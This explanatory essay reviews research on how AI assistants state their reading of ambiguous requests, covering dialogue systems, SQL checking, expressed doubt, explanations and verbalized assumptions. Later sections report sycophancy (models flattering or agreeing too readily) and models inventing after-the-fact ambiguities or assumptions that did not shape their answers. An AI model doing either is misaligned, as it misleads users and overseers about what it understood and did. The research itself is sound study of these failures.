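If the result holds for chats, users will catch more misreadings when an assistant writes "I'm assuming you mean Rochester, New York" than when it puts "New York" in a heading. The heading resembles RoomLine's passing mentions, which callers corrected least often.

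Six of Zou's callers reacted to neither error, although they presumably knew what day it was. Nothing depended on the date, and they may have seen no point in arguing with a test system. A count of corrections doesn't show whether people missed an error or noticed it and didn't care.

### Why implicit verification is awkward to correct

In *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues give the example "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?" If the town is wrong, a caller who answers with a time accepts the wrong town, and a plain "no" doesn't answer the question or show what is wrong.

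Some callers gave up. In one of the Dutch train-timetable calls, a man said he wanted to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the system asked what time he wanted to travel on July 12. He said nothing. The system apologised for not understanding him and repeated the question about July 12.

The wording of other callers' replies also suggests that they found it hard. After a wrong implicit verification, 27 per cent of replies had an unusual word order, such as "Where I want to go to is Amsterdam", compared with about 1 per cent after a correct one. After 10 per cent of the wrong verifications, the caller didn't speak at all. The figures for wrong verifications come from just 29 errors.

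In the same data, 92 per cent of the replies to wrong implicit verifications corrected something. This figure describes how callers object once they have decided to, but it is a poor guide to how many do, because Krahmer and colleagues first set aside 44 exchanges that didn't fit their analysis, including those in which the caller had accepted a wrong result by accident or on purpose.

An interpretation stated in its own sentence is easier to reject, but an assistant can undo this benefit by ending its answer with a question, such as "Would you like tuition fees for any of these?" A student who wanted colleges in Minnesota then has to ignore that question and object to an interpretation stated several paragraphs earlier.

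### What happens after the correction

People who catch an error can't always get it fixed. In *The Impact of Response Wording in Error Correction Subdialogs*, Goldberg, Ostendorf and Kirchhoff print part of a call in which a travel system interprets a caller's request as a flight from Newark to Dhaka. The caller rejects Dhaka and says "the Bahamas" several times. The system then asks which city in Nevada the caller wants to go to, and after another "no" it goes back to Dhaka as the destination.

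That call comes from a collection of 664 in which paid callers tried to arrange trips with nine systems. In *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs*, Shin, Narayanan and colleagues (2002) studied how callers discovered errors and what they did next. Callers who discovered an error through an implicit verification recovered more slowly and less often than callers who discovered one in other ways, such as when the system rejected what they had said or asked again. Goldberg and colleagues, who describe the same study as covering 161 of the calls, report that implicit verification also did worse than explicit verification.

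This may be because the conversation has moved on by the time the caller objects. The errors may also have differed, since a system that rejects a reply has already detected a sign of a problem, whereas one that uses implicit verification proceeds as if it had understood.

Callers who recovered tended to rephrase what they wanted instead of contradicting the system, and to cancel and start again instead of trying to fix a chain of errors. Goldberg and colleagues found that speech recognisers made fewer mistakes when callers rephrased a reply than when they repeated it. Typing removes the recognition problem, but starting again may still be good advice for chat users, because otherwise a long answer about the wrong Rochester stays in the conversation and may influence later replies.

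Telephone callers could also spot errors more easily, because RoomLine mostly misheard things they had just said. A caller who asked for 10 a.m. and heard 2 p.m. could compare the two. A chat user who left out a detail has written nothing to compare with the assistant's guess, so people may catch fewer misreadings in chats than callers caught on the telephone.

### Checking a database query

A time or a town is easy to check, but many requests to assistants involve several choices at once. Researchers who build systems for querying databases in plain language have studied this harder case. In these systems, a model turns the user's question into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and the database runs it. The SQL is a complete and exact statement of how the model read the question, but users can check that reading only if they can follow the SQL.

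Even people who can follow what they are shown may miss a misreading. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) describes ten people who knew SQL using an AI tool to find out how many authors in a database were named Adam. Four of them submitted a query that counted every name containing "Adam", including Douglas Adams and other people called Adams, and gave 39 authors instead of 21. The query ran without an error, and 39 is a believable number.

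*Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (Eyal, Bachar and colleagues, 2023) introduces a plan language that breaks a query into short numbered steps, with the aim of making queries easier to check. One example question asks for the official language of the country whose head of state is Beatrix. The plan finds that country, lists the languages spoken in each country, keeps the official ones and then matches those to the country it found.

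In a test of the plans, four experienced software engineers reviewed about 20 difficult queries written by models, half of them wrong. The engineers saw half the queries as plans and half as SQL, and judged whether each one matched the question.

| Share judged correctly | Shown as a plan | Shown as SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries | 53% | 50% |
| Right queries | 79% | 25% |
| All queries | 67% | 34% |

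The overall difference looks large but falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Almost all of it comes from the correct queries, which the engineers rejected three-quarters of the time in SQL and about a fifth of the time in the plan language. They caught about as many wrong queries in SQL as in the plan language.

When shown the SQL, the engineers also rejected correct queries more often than wrong ones, so they did worse than random guessing. Most of these figures rest on only about 20 judgements, so chance could explain some of this. But the engineers clearly weren't getting much reliable information from the SQL.

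### Explanations, diagrams and dialogue

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, compared more ways of showing people what a query does. They gave 26 people queries that models had got wrong and asked them to fix as many as they could in 45 minutes. For some queries, participants had only the SQL and could edit it. For others they also had one of three aids:

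- An explanation of the query in plain language, one step at a time, with the result of each step and menus for replacing wrong items.
- A diagram of how the parts of the query fit together.
- A chatbot that asked about the query and rewrote it.

| What participants had | Queries fixed | Average time when successful | Participants who ranked it most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL only | 55% | 110 seconds | 7 |
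| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 111 seconds | 13 |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds | 5 |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds | 1 |

None of the aids significantly changed the share of queries fixed or the average time. On easy queries, people were fastest with the SQL alone, at 32 seconds, compared with 56 with the explanation and 96 with the chatbot.

Every query in the study was wrong, so it measured how well people repair errors, not whether they would notice one among correct queries. Participants said the step-by-step explanation helped them find mistakes. One realised something was wrong when they saw that a step had returned no results. They found it less useful for repairs because the menus let them replace an item but not add, remove or rearrange parts of the query. The chatbot sometimes introduced new errors, and when one participant asked it to change a column in one place, it changed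 another as well.

The way Ning and colleagues sorted their results may also have hidden some of the benefit. They counted a query with the SQL-only group whenever a participant ignored an aid and edited the SQL directly. Experts did this more often than beginners and used the explanation for only about half the queries where it was available. The SQL-only group therefore included extra attempts by the people who needed help least.

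A later tool called SQLucid did better, according to Ipeirotis and Zheng. It highlights which parts of the query match which parts of the user's question, explains the query in plain language and lets the user edit it directly. In a test with 30 people, participants completed 85 per cent of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67 per cent with the step-by-step tool from Ning and colleagues' comparison and 56 per cent with the chatbot.

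Perhaps seeing an interpretation helps people more when they can also see which of their words it came from and change it immediately. An assistant could quote the unclear word, as in "I took 'popular' to mean having the most students", and add a button for each alternative.

### Satisfied users with wrong answers

Ipeirotis and Zheng's own experiment compared the AI tool with writing SQL by hand. They gave 20 analysts and graduate students 12 questions each. Ten used the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and always displayed its SQL in an editable box. The other ten wrote their own queries. Those with the tool took about 31 per cent less time per question but answered 46 per cent correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the others. The gap in accuracy was not statistically significant, and part of it came from one participant for whom the tool kept timing out.

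The AI group submitted 65 wrong answers. In 34 of these, the query ran normally and returned a plausible result, so only a comparison with the question could have revealed the error. The group that wrote its own SQL submitted 26 wrong answers of this kind, so people also overlook mistakes in queries they wrote themselves.

These figures don't give a catch rate, because the tool didn't record the queries it first proposed. Participants caught half of the misreadings if they corrected another 34 before submitting, and about 90% if they corrected 300. The questions also came with hints about which columns to use, removing much of the ambiguity a real request might have.

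Eleven participants, four of whom had used the AI tool, talked clearly enough during the tasks for the researchers to compare their remarks with their results. The four AI users gave a correct final answer in 57 per cent of the tasks where they said something positive, such as that a query looked right, and in 38 per cent of the tasks where they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the other seven, the two rates were almost the same, at 65 and 67 per cent. Confusion was a better guide to accuracy, as the AI users were right in 31 per cent of the tasks where they sounded confused and 67 per cent of the others.

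A thumbs-up or a "thanks" in a chat may be equally poor evidence that the assistant understood the request. Ipeirotis and Zheng leave open whether users would catch a plausible query that is subtly wrong. Their participants knew SQL, but a manager who doesn't could check only the answer or a description of the query in words. Even an accurate description can be of little help. For example, "authors whose name contains 'Adam'" correctly describes what the faulty query counted, but the manager would still have to realize that this includes Douglas Adams.

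### What repairs in chat logs can show

Shaikh and colleagues found plenty of corrections in chat logs. But researchers can't calculate from the logs what share of misreadings users catch, because they can't count the ones that users let pass.

Even the corrections are hard to count. Searching for phrases such as "no, I meant" could miss many of them. In the Dutch telephone calls, only 15 per cent of replies to wrong implicit verifications contained "no" or a similar word, and in Bohus's calls 33 per cent did. Many callers just gave the right information. A chat user may do the same by typing "colleges in Rochester Minnesota", which looks like a new request.

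Combining several clues works much better. Krahmer and colleagues trained a program to detect the system's errors from features of its question and the caller's reply. Using two clues, whether the caller confirmed anything and how much the caller corrected, the program was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for always guessing that there was no error. But people had labelled the clues by hand, and the program didn't count an error if the caller explicitly accepted it. A similar program could find many more repairs in chat logs, but it couldn't find the misreadings that users accepted.

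### An experiment to measure the catch rate

Researchers could avoid this problem by deciding in advance what each user wants. They might tell a participant that her brother is moving to Minnesota to work at a hospital in Rochester, and ask her to find a nearby college where he can take evening classes. She would then ask an assistant for colleges in Rochester and choose one. The assistant's answer would be based on either the right reading or a wrong one that the researchers planted. Zheng and colleagues also planted mistakes in their experiment on clarifying questions.

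The researchers would assign each participant at random to one way of showing the interpretation:

| Version | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Silent | A list of colleges, with no state |
| Heading | "Popular colleges in Rochester, New York", then the list |
| Sentence first | "I'm assuming you mean Rochester, New York", then the list |
| Sentence last | The list, then the same sentence |

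Because the lists would be identical, any difference in how many misreadings people caught would come from the statement. Comparing the heading with the sentence would also repeat Zou's test in written form.

Most answers should follow the right reading. If half were wrong, participants would soon learn to check everything, which people don't do with an assistant that usually understands them. Each participant could handle ten requests on different subjects, with one planted misreading after the first few.

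The correct answers would also show how often people raise false alarms by objecting to a correct reading. Suppose one version leads people to catch 50 per cent of misreadings and object to 1 per cent of correct readings, while a more insistent version leads them to catch 60 per cent and object to 20 per cent. In 1,000 requests with 100 misreadings, people shown the more insistent version would catch ten more misreadings but make 171 more needless objections. RoomLine's callers almost never objected to details it had understood correctly, but the engineers in Eyal and colleagues' study rejected most of the correct SQL, so false alarms probably depend on how easy the interpretation is to understand.

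Participants should also get something for a correct choice, such as a bonus payment, or they may let errors pass as Zou's callers did. After each participant finishes, the researchers could ask which Rochester the planted answer was about. Participants who say New York but didn't object noticed the state, and either didn't see that it was wrong or didn't bother to say so. A clearer statement would do little for them. It might help participants who don't know which Rochester it was, since they probably never took in the statement.

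The requests should vary in how easily a participant could spot the error without help. For some, participants should know enough to recognise a wrong answer, and for others they should know only what they want. Others should be like the World Cup question, where the participant doesn't know there is more than one possible answer. An average across all three kinds could hide a large benefit for one of them.

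Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Zou's. If people catch 30 per cent of misreadings without a statement and 50 per cent with one, researchers would need about 93 participants per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the statement raises the figure only to 40 per cent, they would need about 356 per version.

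## What a stated reading costs in length, trust and attention

The comparison assumed that each user takes three seconds to read a stated interpretation, which seems about right for a short sentence. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, people spent an average of 55 to 81 seconds reviewing answers of about 200 words. At that pace, "I'm assuming you mean Rochester, New York" takes two to three seconds to read.

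Besides taking time to read, a statement of how the assistant understood the request may irritate people. Someone who sees that the assistant has understood one thing may also check everything else less carefully.

### Irritation and repetition

*A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) tested explicit, implicit and final confirmations as ways for a spoken dialogue system to check what it had understood. Users preferred the final confirmation, which took fewer turns, when the system made no errors, but preferred explicit confirmation when it made one.

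An assistant can't tell in advance whether it will misread a request, so it can't always give people the style they would prefer. If it usually guesses right, most users will want fewer confirmations. Users who never discover a misreading will probably want fewer too, so satisfaction ratings will tend to understate the value of stating the interpretation.

Repetition is a problem in itself. In *User Impressions of System Questions to Acquire Lexical Knowledge during Dialogues*, Komatani, Ono and colleagues (2022) studied a system that learns unfamiliar words by asking users about them, either directly or by including its guess in a question. Repeating the same type of question annoyed users and gave them a worse impression of the system, even when the questions' content was correct. An assistant that begins every reply with "I'm assuming you mean" may be just as annoying, though a statement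 is easier to skip than a question. It can avoid some of the repetition by putting its interpretation in a heading or leaving it out once the user has accepted it. For example, after a conversation about colleges in Rochester, New York, an answer about rents there doesn't need to name the state again.

The same line of research offers a way to learn from users' reactions. In *Lexical Acquisition through Implicit Confirmations over Multiple Dialogues*, Ono, Takeda and colleagues (2017) used implicit confirmation to avoid asking repetitive explicit questions, but this made it harder to determine whether a guess was right. Komatani and colleagues later found that combining several users' responses to the same guess identified correct guesses more precisely than using one user's response. Similarly, if many people who get a list for Rochester, New York, reply that they meant Minnesota, an AI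 company has reason to change the default or have the assistant ask.

Research on other kinds of caveats is only a rough guide to how people will react to stated interpretations. For example, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, groups refusals with disclaimers and detects both by phrases such as "as an AI" and "I am unable to help". It would not count a sentence that says which Rochester the answer is about.

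Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, studied disclaimers such as "This is general information, not medical advice." He collected 378 ratings of short passages from 52 people and found that the disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. But the average rating was 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.26 when there was one at the top, so the ratings can't be a good measure of a disclaimer's influence.

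Todkar suggests that people stop noticing standard warnings because they see them so often. This is plausible, and the same could happen to stated interpretations if an assistant added one to every answer. An interpretation such as "New York" is at least specific to its answer, whereas the warning "may be inaccurate or incomplete" could appear on any answer.

People may benefit from parts of an answer that they dislike. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared eight styles of AI advice in a fact-checking task and found that the styles people preferred consistently differed from those that improved their accuracy. Adversarial styles improved accuracy by making people scrutinise the claims more. A company that shortens replies in response to user feedback, as OpenAI has done, could therefore remove sentences that users disliked but that helped them.

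### Feeling understood and checking less

A stated reading can do harm if it reassures people too much, even when it annoys nobody. The closest evidence is an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, published in November 2026, although it tested clarifying questions rather than stated readings.

The researchers asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing earbuds, finding an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Each task had three requirements, which stayed on the screen, and left three preferences open. Half the participants received an answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's answer followed their choices. Everyone did three tasks. The answer met all the requirements in one task and broke one requirement in each of the other two.

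In one task, participants needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves and respect their choice, but still recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the mistake by comparing the answer with the requirements. They either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

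| Result | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty paragraphs not marked for changes | 57% | 66% | No |
| Faulty answers where the written request named the mistake | 38% | 30% | No |
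| Faulty answers where people later said they had noticed the mistake | 50% | 40% | No |
| Answers where people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

People who had answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of their requirements and preferences higher, at an average of 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9. They were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check. These differences were significant, but their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

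The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers. They don't seem to have made people worse at telling the two apart, since the gap between the acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the assistant had matched its answers to the preferences of people who answered questions but had picked options at random for the others. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent of tasks.

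Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty, far more than most users would tolerate. If 90 answers in 100 were correct, the same changes in acceptance would mean that users asked to change a correct answer about 13 or 14 fewer times and accepted about one more faulty answer.

More worryingly, people were more likely to miss mistakes in the parts of an answer that the assistant had asked about. Participants named the mistake 23 per cent of the time when it concerned a decision the assistant had asked about, and 37 per cent when it concerned the decision it had not asked about. They accepted the whole answer unchanged 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 43 per cent in the second. Both differences were significant, but the time participants spent reviewing the answers did not differ significantly.

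Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Someone who has answered a question and sees the assistant follow their choice may consider that part of the task settled. Or the paragraph may look right to them because it fits what they said they wanted. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

A stated interpretation could also make people feel a matter is settled. Suppose a user asks for a laptop that weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, and the assistant says it is assuming a budget of $1,000. If the budget is right, the user may feel understood and fail to notice that the recommended laptop weighs two kilograms. The effect may be weaker than if the assistant had asked about the budget, because the user hasn't discussed it and stating the assumption doesn't make the laptop suit him any better.

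A wrong interpretation could have the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues' assistant always followed the preferences people gave it. A student who wants colleges in Minnesota and reads "I'm assuming you mean Rochester, New York" will see that the assistant has misunderstood him, and may read the rest more carefully. But if the assistant usually guesses well, its stated interpretations will reassure more people than they alert.

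Stating the interpretation may reassure people so that they catch fewer of an answer's other mistakes, and even a small drop could cancel the benefit. Suppose one answer in ten contains another mistake that, if uncaught, wastes as much time as a misreading. In the original comparison, when an uncaught misreading wasted 200 seconds, stating the interpretation saved an average of 0.6 seconds over answering silently. That saving would disappear if people became just over three percentage points less likely to catch the other mistakes. If each uncaught mistake wasted 300 seconds, the saving would disappear at about nine points.

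In the experiment, people accepted faulty answers 13 points more often after answering questions. If stating and asking both made people 13 points less likely to catch other mistakes, stating the interpretation would never be the fastest option. It would be faster than a silent answer only when a mistake wasted more than about 450 seconds, and at that point asking would be faster than both. Nobody knows whether a single sentence stating the interpretation has an effect close to this large. Researchers could find out by adding a group that sees the assistant's assumptions instead of answering questions, and putting mistakes both in the parts those assumptions cover and elsewhere.

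Zheng and colleagues themselves propose something close to a stated interpretation, in which the assistant shows which parts of a recommendation follow the user's preferences, which requirements it has checked, and which conclusions depend on assumptions. They warn that simply marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people even less careful. By the same reasoning, "I'm assuming a budget of $1,000" is better than "I've matched this to your needs", which reassures the user about the whole recommendation without giving him anything specific to check.

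Some people also accept mistakes they have seen. Participants who later said they had noticed a broken requirement had still left the faulty paragraph unmarked 24 per cent of the time. The researchers had explained the mistake before asking, so some may have wrongly remembered noticing it. Others may have decided that the mistake didn't matter enough to justify writing a request, especially since nobody was going to buy the lock.

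### Expressing doubt

When an assistant says "I'm assuming", it admits that it could be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to a more direct admission of doubt. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

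| Version | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy, compared with no expressed doubt. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects that were not significant. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, which is less surprising given how often the AI was wrong.

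The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. It still helped, apparently by making people more cautious. In an exploratory analysis of the group that saw first-person doubt, people got 52 per cent of the questions right when the AI was wrong and expressed doubt, compared with 44 per cent when it was wrong and did not. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92 to 89 per cent. But this group was less inclined to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt.

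These results apply only partly to stated readings, because doubt about facts calls for a different check from doubt about what the user meant. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 per cent of the others. A search can settle a medical question, but it won't reveal that the assistant answered about a different Rochester from the one the user meant.

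An assistant could express doubt and state its reading together, as in "I'm not sure which Rochester you mean, so these are colleges in New York". People might notice this more than a heading, and it makes clear that the doubt is about the question. A vaguer opening might make a student in upstate New York distrust a good list. The assistant should use such wording sparingly. Half of the answers that Kim and colleagues' participants saw expressed doubt, and one participant complained that the system was "very non-committal".

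Adding detail may not help people judge an answer. According to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the length of a model's explanation affected people's confidence in its answers, but longer explanations didn't make them better at telling which answers were likely to be correct.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing a model's uncertainty on 192 people who answered difficult medical questions. Some saw one score for the whole response, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and others saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each.

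Highlighting words increased agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent. The diagram reduced how often people clicked on links, from 56 to 32 per cent of questions, and how often they searched the web, from 34 to 25 per cent. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the diagram may have felt able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. The methods of calculating and displaying uncertainty also differed between groups, so the results may not be due to the level of detail alone.

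When an assistant lists every assumption behind a long report, users may take the list as a sign of thoroughness and check less. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that people reading a long response still have to decide which of the uncertain parts deserve their attention. A user who sees 20 assumptions may overlook the one that makes the report useless to him, so the two or three most important ones should come first.

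### Explanations and sources

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested researchers' hope that people would catch more of an AI's mistakes if it explained its answers. The 1,626 participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, so they did no better overall than when they saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it.

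In the pilot study, when the AI highlighted the words that supported its judgement of a beer review, people relied on it more even when it was wrong. This effect was weaker when it also highlighted words that supported the opposite judgement. An assistant that writes "New York, not Minnesota" might similarly prompt a student to consider the alternative. But people in the pilot did better overall when they saw only the evidence for the AI's choice. Bansal and colleagues then tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure, which did not significantly improve accuracy either.

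Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked at explanations and sources together. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation of one paragraph, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. These are the results for wrong answers:

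| What came with the wrong answer | People agreed with it | People were likely to ask a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 68% | 47% |
| Both | 77% | 26% |

Explanations also increased agreement with correct answers, from 67 to 78 per cent when there were no sources.

The drop in follow-up questions matters because stated interpretations work only if users write back. If people treat a stated interpretation as a kind of explanation, it could make an answer feel complete and discourage them from replying. However, Kim and colleagues' participants mostly didn't know the facts, so they had little to compare an explanation with, whereas a student who asks about Rochester knows which one he wants.

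A wrong stated interpretation may be more like an explanation that contradicts itself, because the user can see the conflict without being an expert. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it was consistent. This is some evidence that visible conflicts help people reject wrong answers, though they still agreed most of the time. With only three such questions, their subject matter may also explain the difference.

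Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time if they clicked on a source and 24 per cent if they had sources but didn't click. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can also increase trust when they offer only weak support.

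Even with good sources, a reader may not notice a misreading, as with the research agents' reports on incomplete questions. A student who wanted colleges in Minnesota could follow each link in a list of New York colleges and find the enrolment figures correct.

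## Whether the stated reading is the one the answer follows

A stated interpretation helps users only if the whole answer follows it. Suppose an assistant writes "I'm assuming you mean Rochester, New York" above a list that includes Rochester Community and Technical College, which is in Minnesota. A student who wants to study in New York sees nothing to correct in the statement and may apply to a college in the wrong state.

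A statement can also be incomplete. If the assistant correctly names the state but doesn't mention that it left out two-year colleges, a student who wants one won't know why the list is no use to him.

The assistant may also write the statement afterward, to fit an answer it would have given anyway. For example, a tenant asks whether a clause in her lease is normal, and the assistant reassures her and adds, "I assumed you wanted to know whether it's safe to sign." But it may reassure everyone who asks about a lease. This does little harm until she replies that she wanted grounds to negotiate. If the assumption never influenced the answer, correcting it may only get her the same reassurance in different words.

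Language models write a reply from start to finish, and each word depends on the words before it, so a stated reading can influence the answer only if it comes first. Even then, the answer may not follow the stated reading, or the model's hidden reasoning may have already determined a reading before the model states one.

An answer can follow the stated reading and still be poor. Some of Wen and colleagues' research agents stated an assumption but answered poorly, perhaps because the assumption was wrong and they followed it.

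### Asking models what they assume

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models what they assumed about a user's purpose and called the replies verbalized assumptions. They wanted to explain sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

One prompt asked for three possible descriptions of the user, each with a probability, and then an answer. In one case, a user felt left out because a friend hadn't invited her to a wedding. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave a 50 per cent probability that she was hurt and wanted validation, 30 per cent that she was confused and wanted an explanation, and 20 per cent that she was angry and wanted empathy. Other prompts asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine fixed questions, such as how much the user wanted emotional support or information.

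Users would have good reason to correct some of these assumptions. The researchers had GPT-4o write questions that implicitly sought reassurance, such as "Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying." People thought such questions called for reassurance or emotional support 94 per cent of the time when they imagined someone asking another person, but only 58 per cent when they imagined asking an AI. The models' scores for the assumption that the user wanted validation were high, as if the user were talking to a person.

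To find out whether the scores reflected anything inside the models, Cheng and colleagues used linear probes. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. The researchers trained 63 probes to predict the scores from the activations that users' requests produced in two Llama models. This table shows how often a probe ranked a request with a high score above one with a low score, where guessing would give 0.5:

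| Activations from | Gemini's scores | GPT-4o's scores | Llama 70B's scores | Llama 8B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 | Not tested |
| Llama 8B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

If a model's statements described something particular to that model, its activations should predict its own scores better than other models' scores. Llama 70B's activations did, by a small margin, but Llama 8B's were worst at predicting its own scores. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's scores were too poor to be useful. But the probes may also have picked up features of the request that any model could detect.

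The researchers then used the probes to steer the models' behaviour, adding a multiple of a probe's weights to a model's activations while it wrote its reply. Steering towards "the user wants emotional support" made replies more validating, and steering towards "the user wants information" made them less so. Steering had weaker and less consistent effects on whether models corrected users' factual mistakes. Steering towards "the user wants an objective view" made replies more hedged, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

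Steering therefore shows that these patterns in the activations influence replies. If the models' stated assumptions describe the patterns, steering should change those statements too. It did so in the expected direction for 17 of the 27 probes on Llama 70B and 15 of the 36 on Llama 8B. This is modest evidence of faithfulness for the larger model and weak evidence for the smaller one. Cheng and colleagues say they haven't identified a unique internal state that holds an assumption, and they don't claim the statements are beliefs.

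Asking a model to state its assumptions can also change its answer. After models had scored the user on the fixed points, their replies were at least as sycophantic as usual. The stated assumptions may accurately describe the reply that follows them, but not the reply the user would have received if the model had not been asked.

### Showing a model its own answers

A developer can ask a model the same question many times and see which readings its answers follow, instead of asking it what it assumes. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this method, which they call belief-augmented generation, in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* The model answers a question ten times, with some randomness so the answers can differ. It then receives all ten answers in a new prompt and decides whether to answer the user, ask a clarifying question or decline to answer.

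In one example, a user asks who plays the queen in *Game of Thrones*. Some of the model's answers name Emilia Clarke, who plays Daenerys Targaryen, and others name Lena Headey, who plays Cersei Lannister. After seeing these answers, the model asks which queen the user means and gives Daenerys and Cersei as examples. The simulated user replies that he means Margaery Tyrell. The model answers ten more times, finds that nine of the answers agree, and correctly names Natalie Dormer.

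The researchers tested six models on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA. These are the results with the simplest of their three prompts:

| Model | Answering directly | Told it could ask or decline | Also shown its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.9% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 45.3% | 46.8% | 54.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.7% | 29.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1% | 34.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 63.8% |
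| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 68.8% |

The percentages leave out questions that the model declined to answer, so a model could raise its score by declining the ones it would have got wrong. Declining them accounts for most of the improvement in the two Qwen models. Gemini's smaller improvement came more evenly from declining, clarifying and answering directly.

Seeing its own answers doesn't always help a model describe its uncertainty correctly. Ten answers to the same question may differ because the question has several readings or because the model doesn't know the facts, and models often couldn't tell which. Sometimes they invented an ambiguity to explain their mistakes. For example, when the answers named different actors for one film role, a model might suppose that there were several adaptations of the film when there was only one. If an assistant then wrote "I'm assuming you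 mean the original film", it would be giving a false explanation that it made up after producing the answers.

### Whether models can report their own uncertainty

Baan and colleagues also argue that a model can't draw on its own uncertainty just because it is prompted to. They measured how much each model's ten answers disagreed. When Qwen3 14B and Gemini were given their own answers, they usually replied directly if the answers agreed, and asked a question or declined to answer more often as disagreement grew. When the same models were given only the instructions, their choices didn't vary with the amount of disagreement.

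Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*. They asked models to summarise all the answers they might give to a question, then compared each summary with 50 answers from the same model. They hid words in further answers and had a second model guess them, once with the summary and once with the 50 answers. The summary got a lower, better score when the two sets of guesses were closer.

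Qwen2.5 72B scored 91 when it gave its usual answer without a summary, on a measure where lower is better. It scored 94 when asked to summarise the possible answers, and 96 when it reasoned about them first. It did best, at 84, when it could read 20 of its own answers before writing the summary. Models trained to reason at length showed the same pattern. In 36 per cent of questions, Qwen mentioned several possible answers after reasoning, even though its sampled answers were all the same. An assistant could similarly warn a user about readings that it would never have followed.

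The probe results suggest that models represent what users want, but a match between a model's statements and its activations isn't enough to show that the model has access to those activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. In one experiment, when the labels were no longer linked to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always guessing the more common label. The models had probably worked out the labels from the text, without access to their activations.

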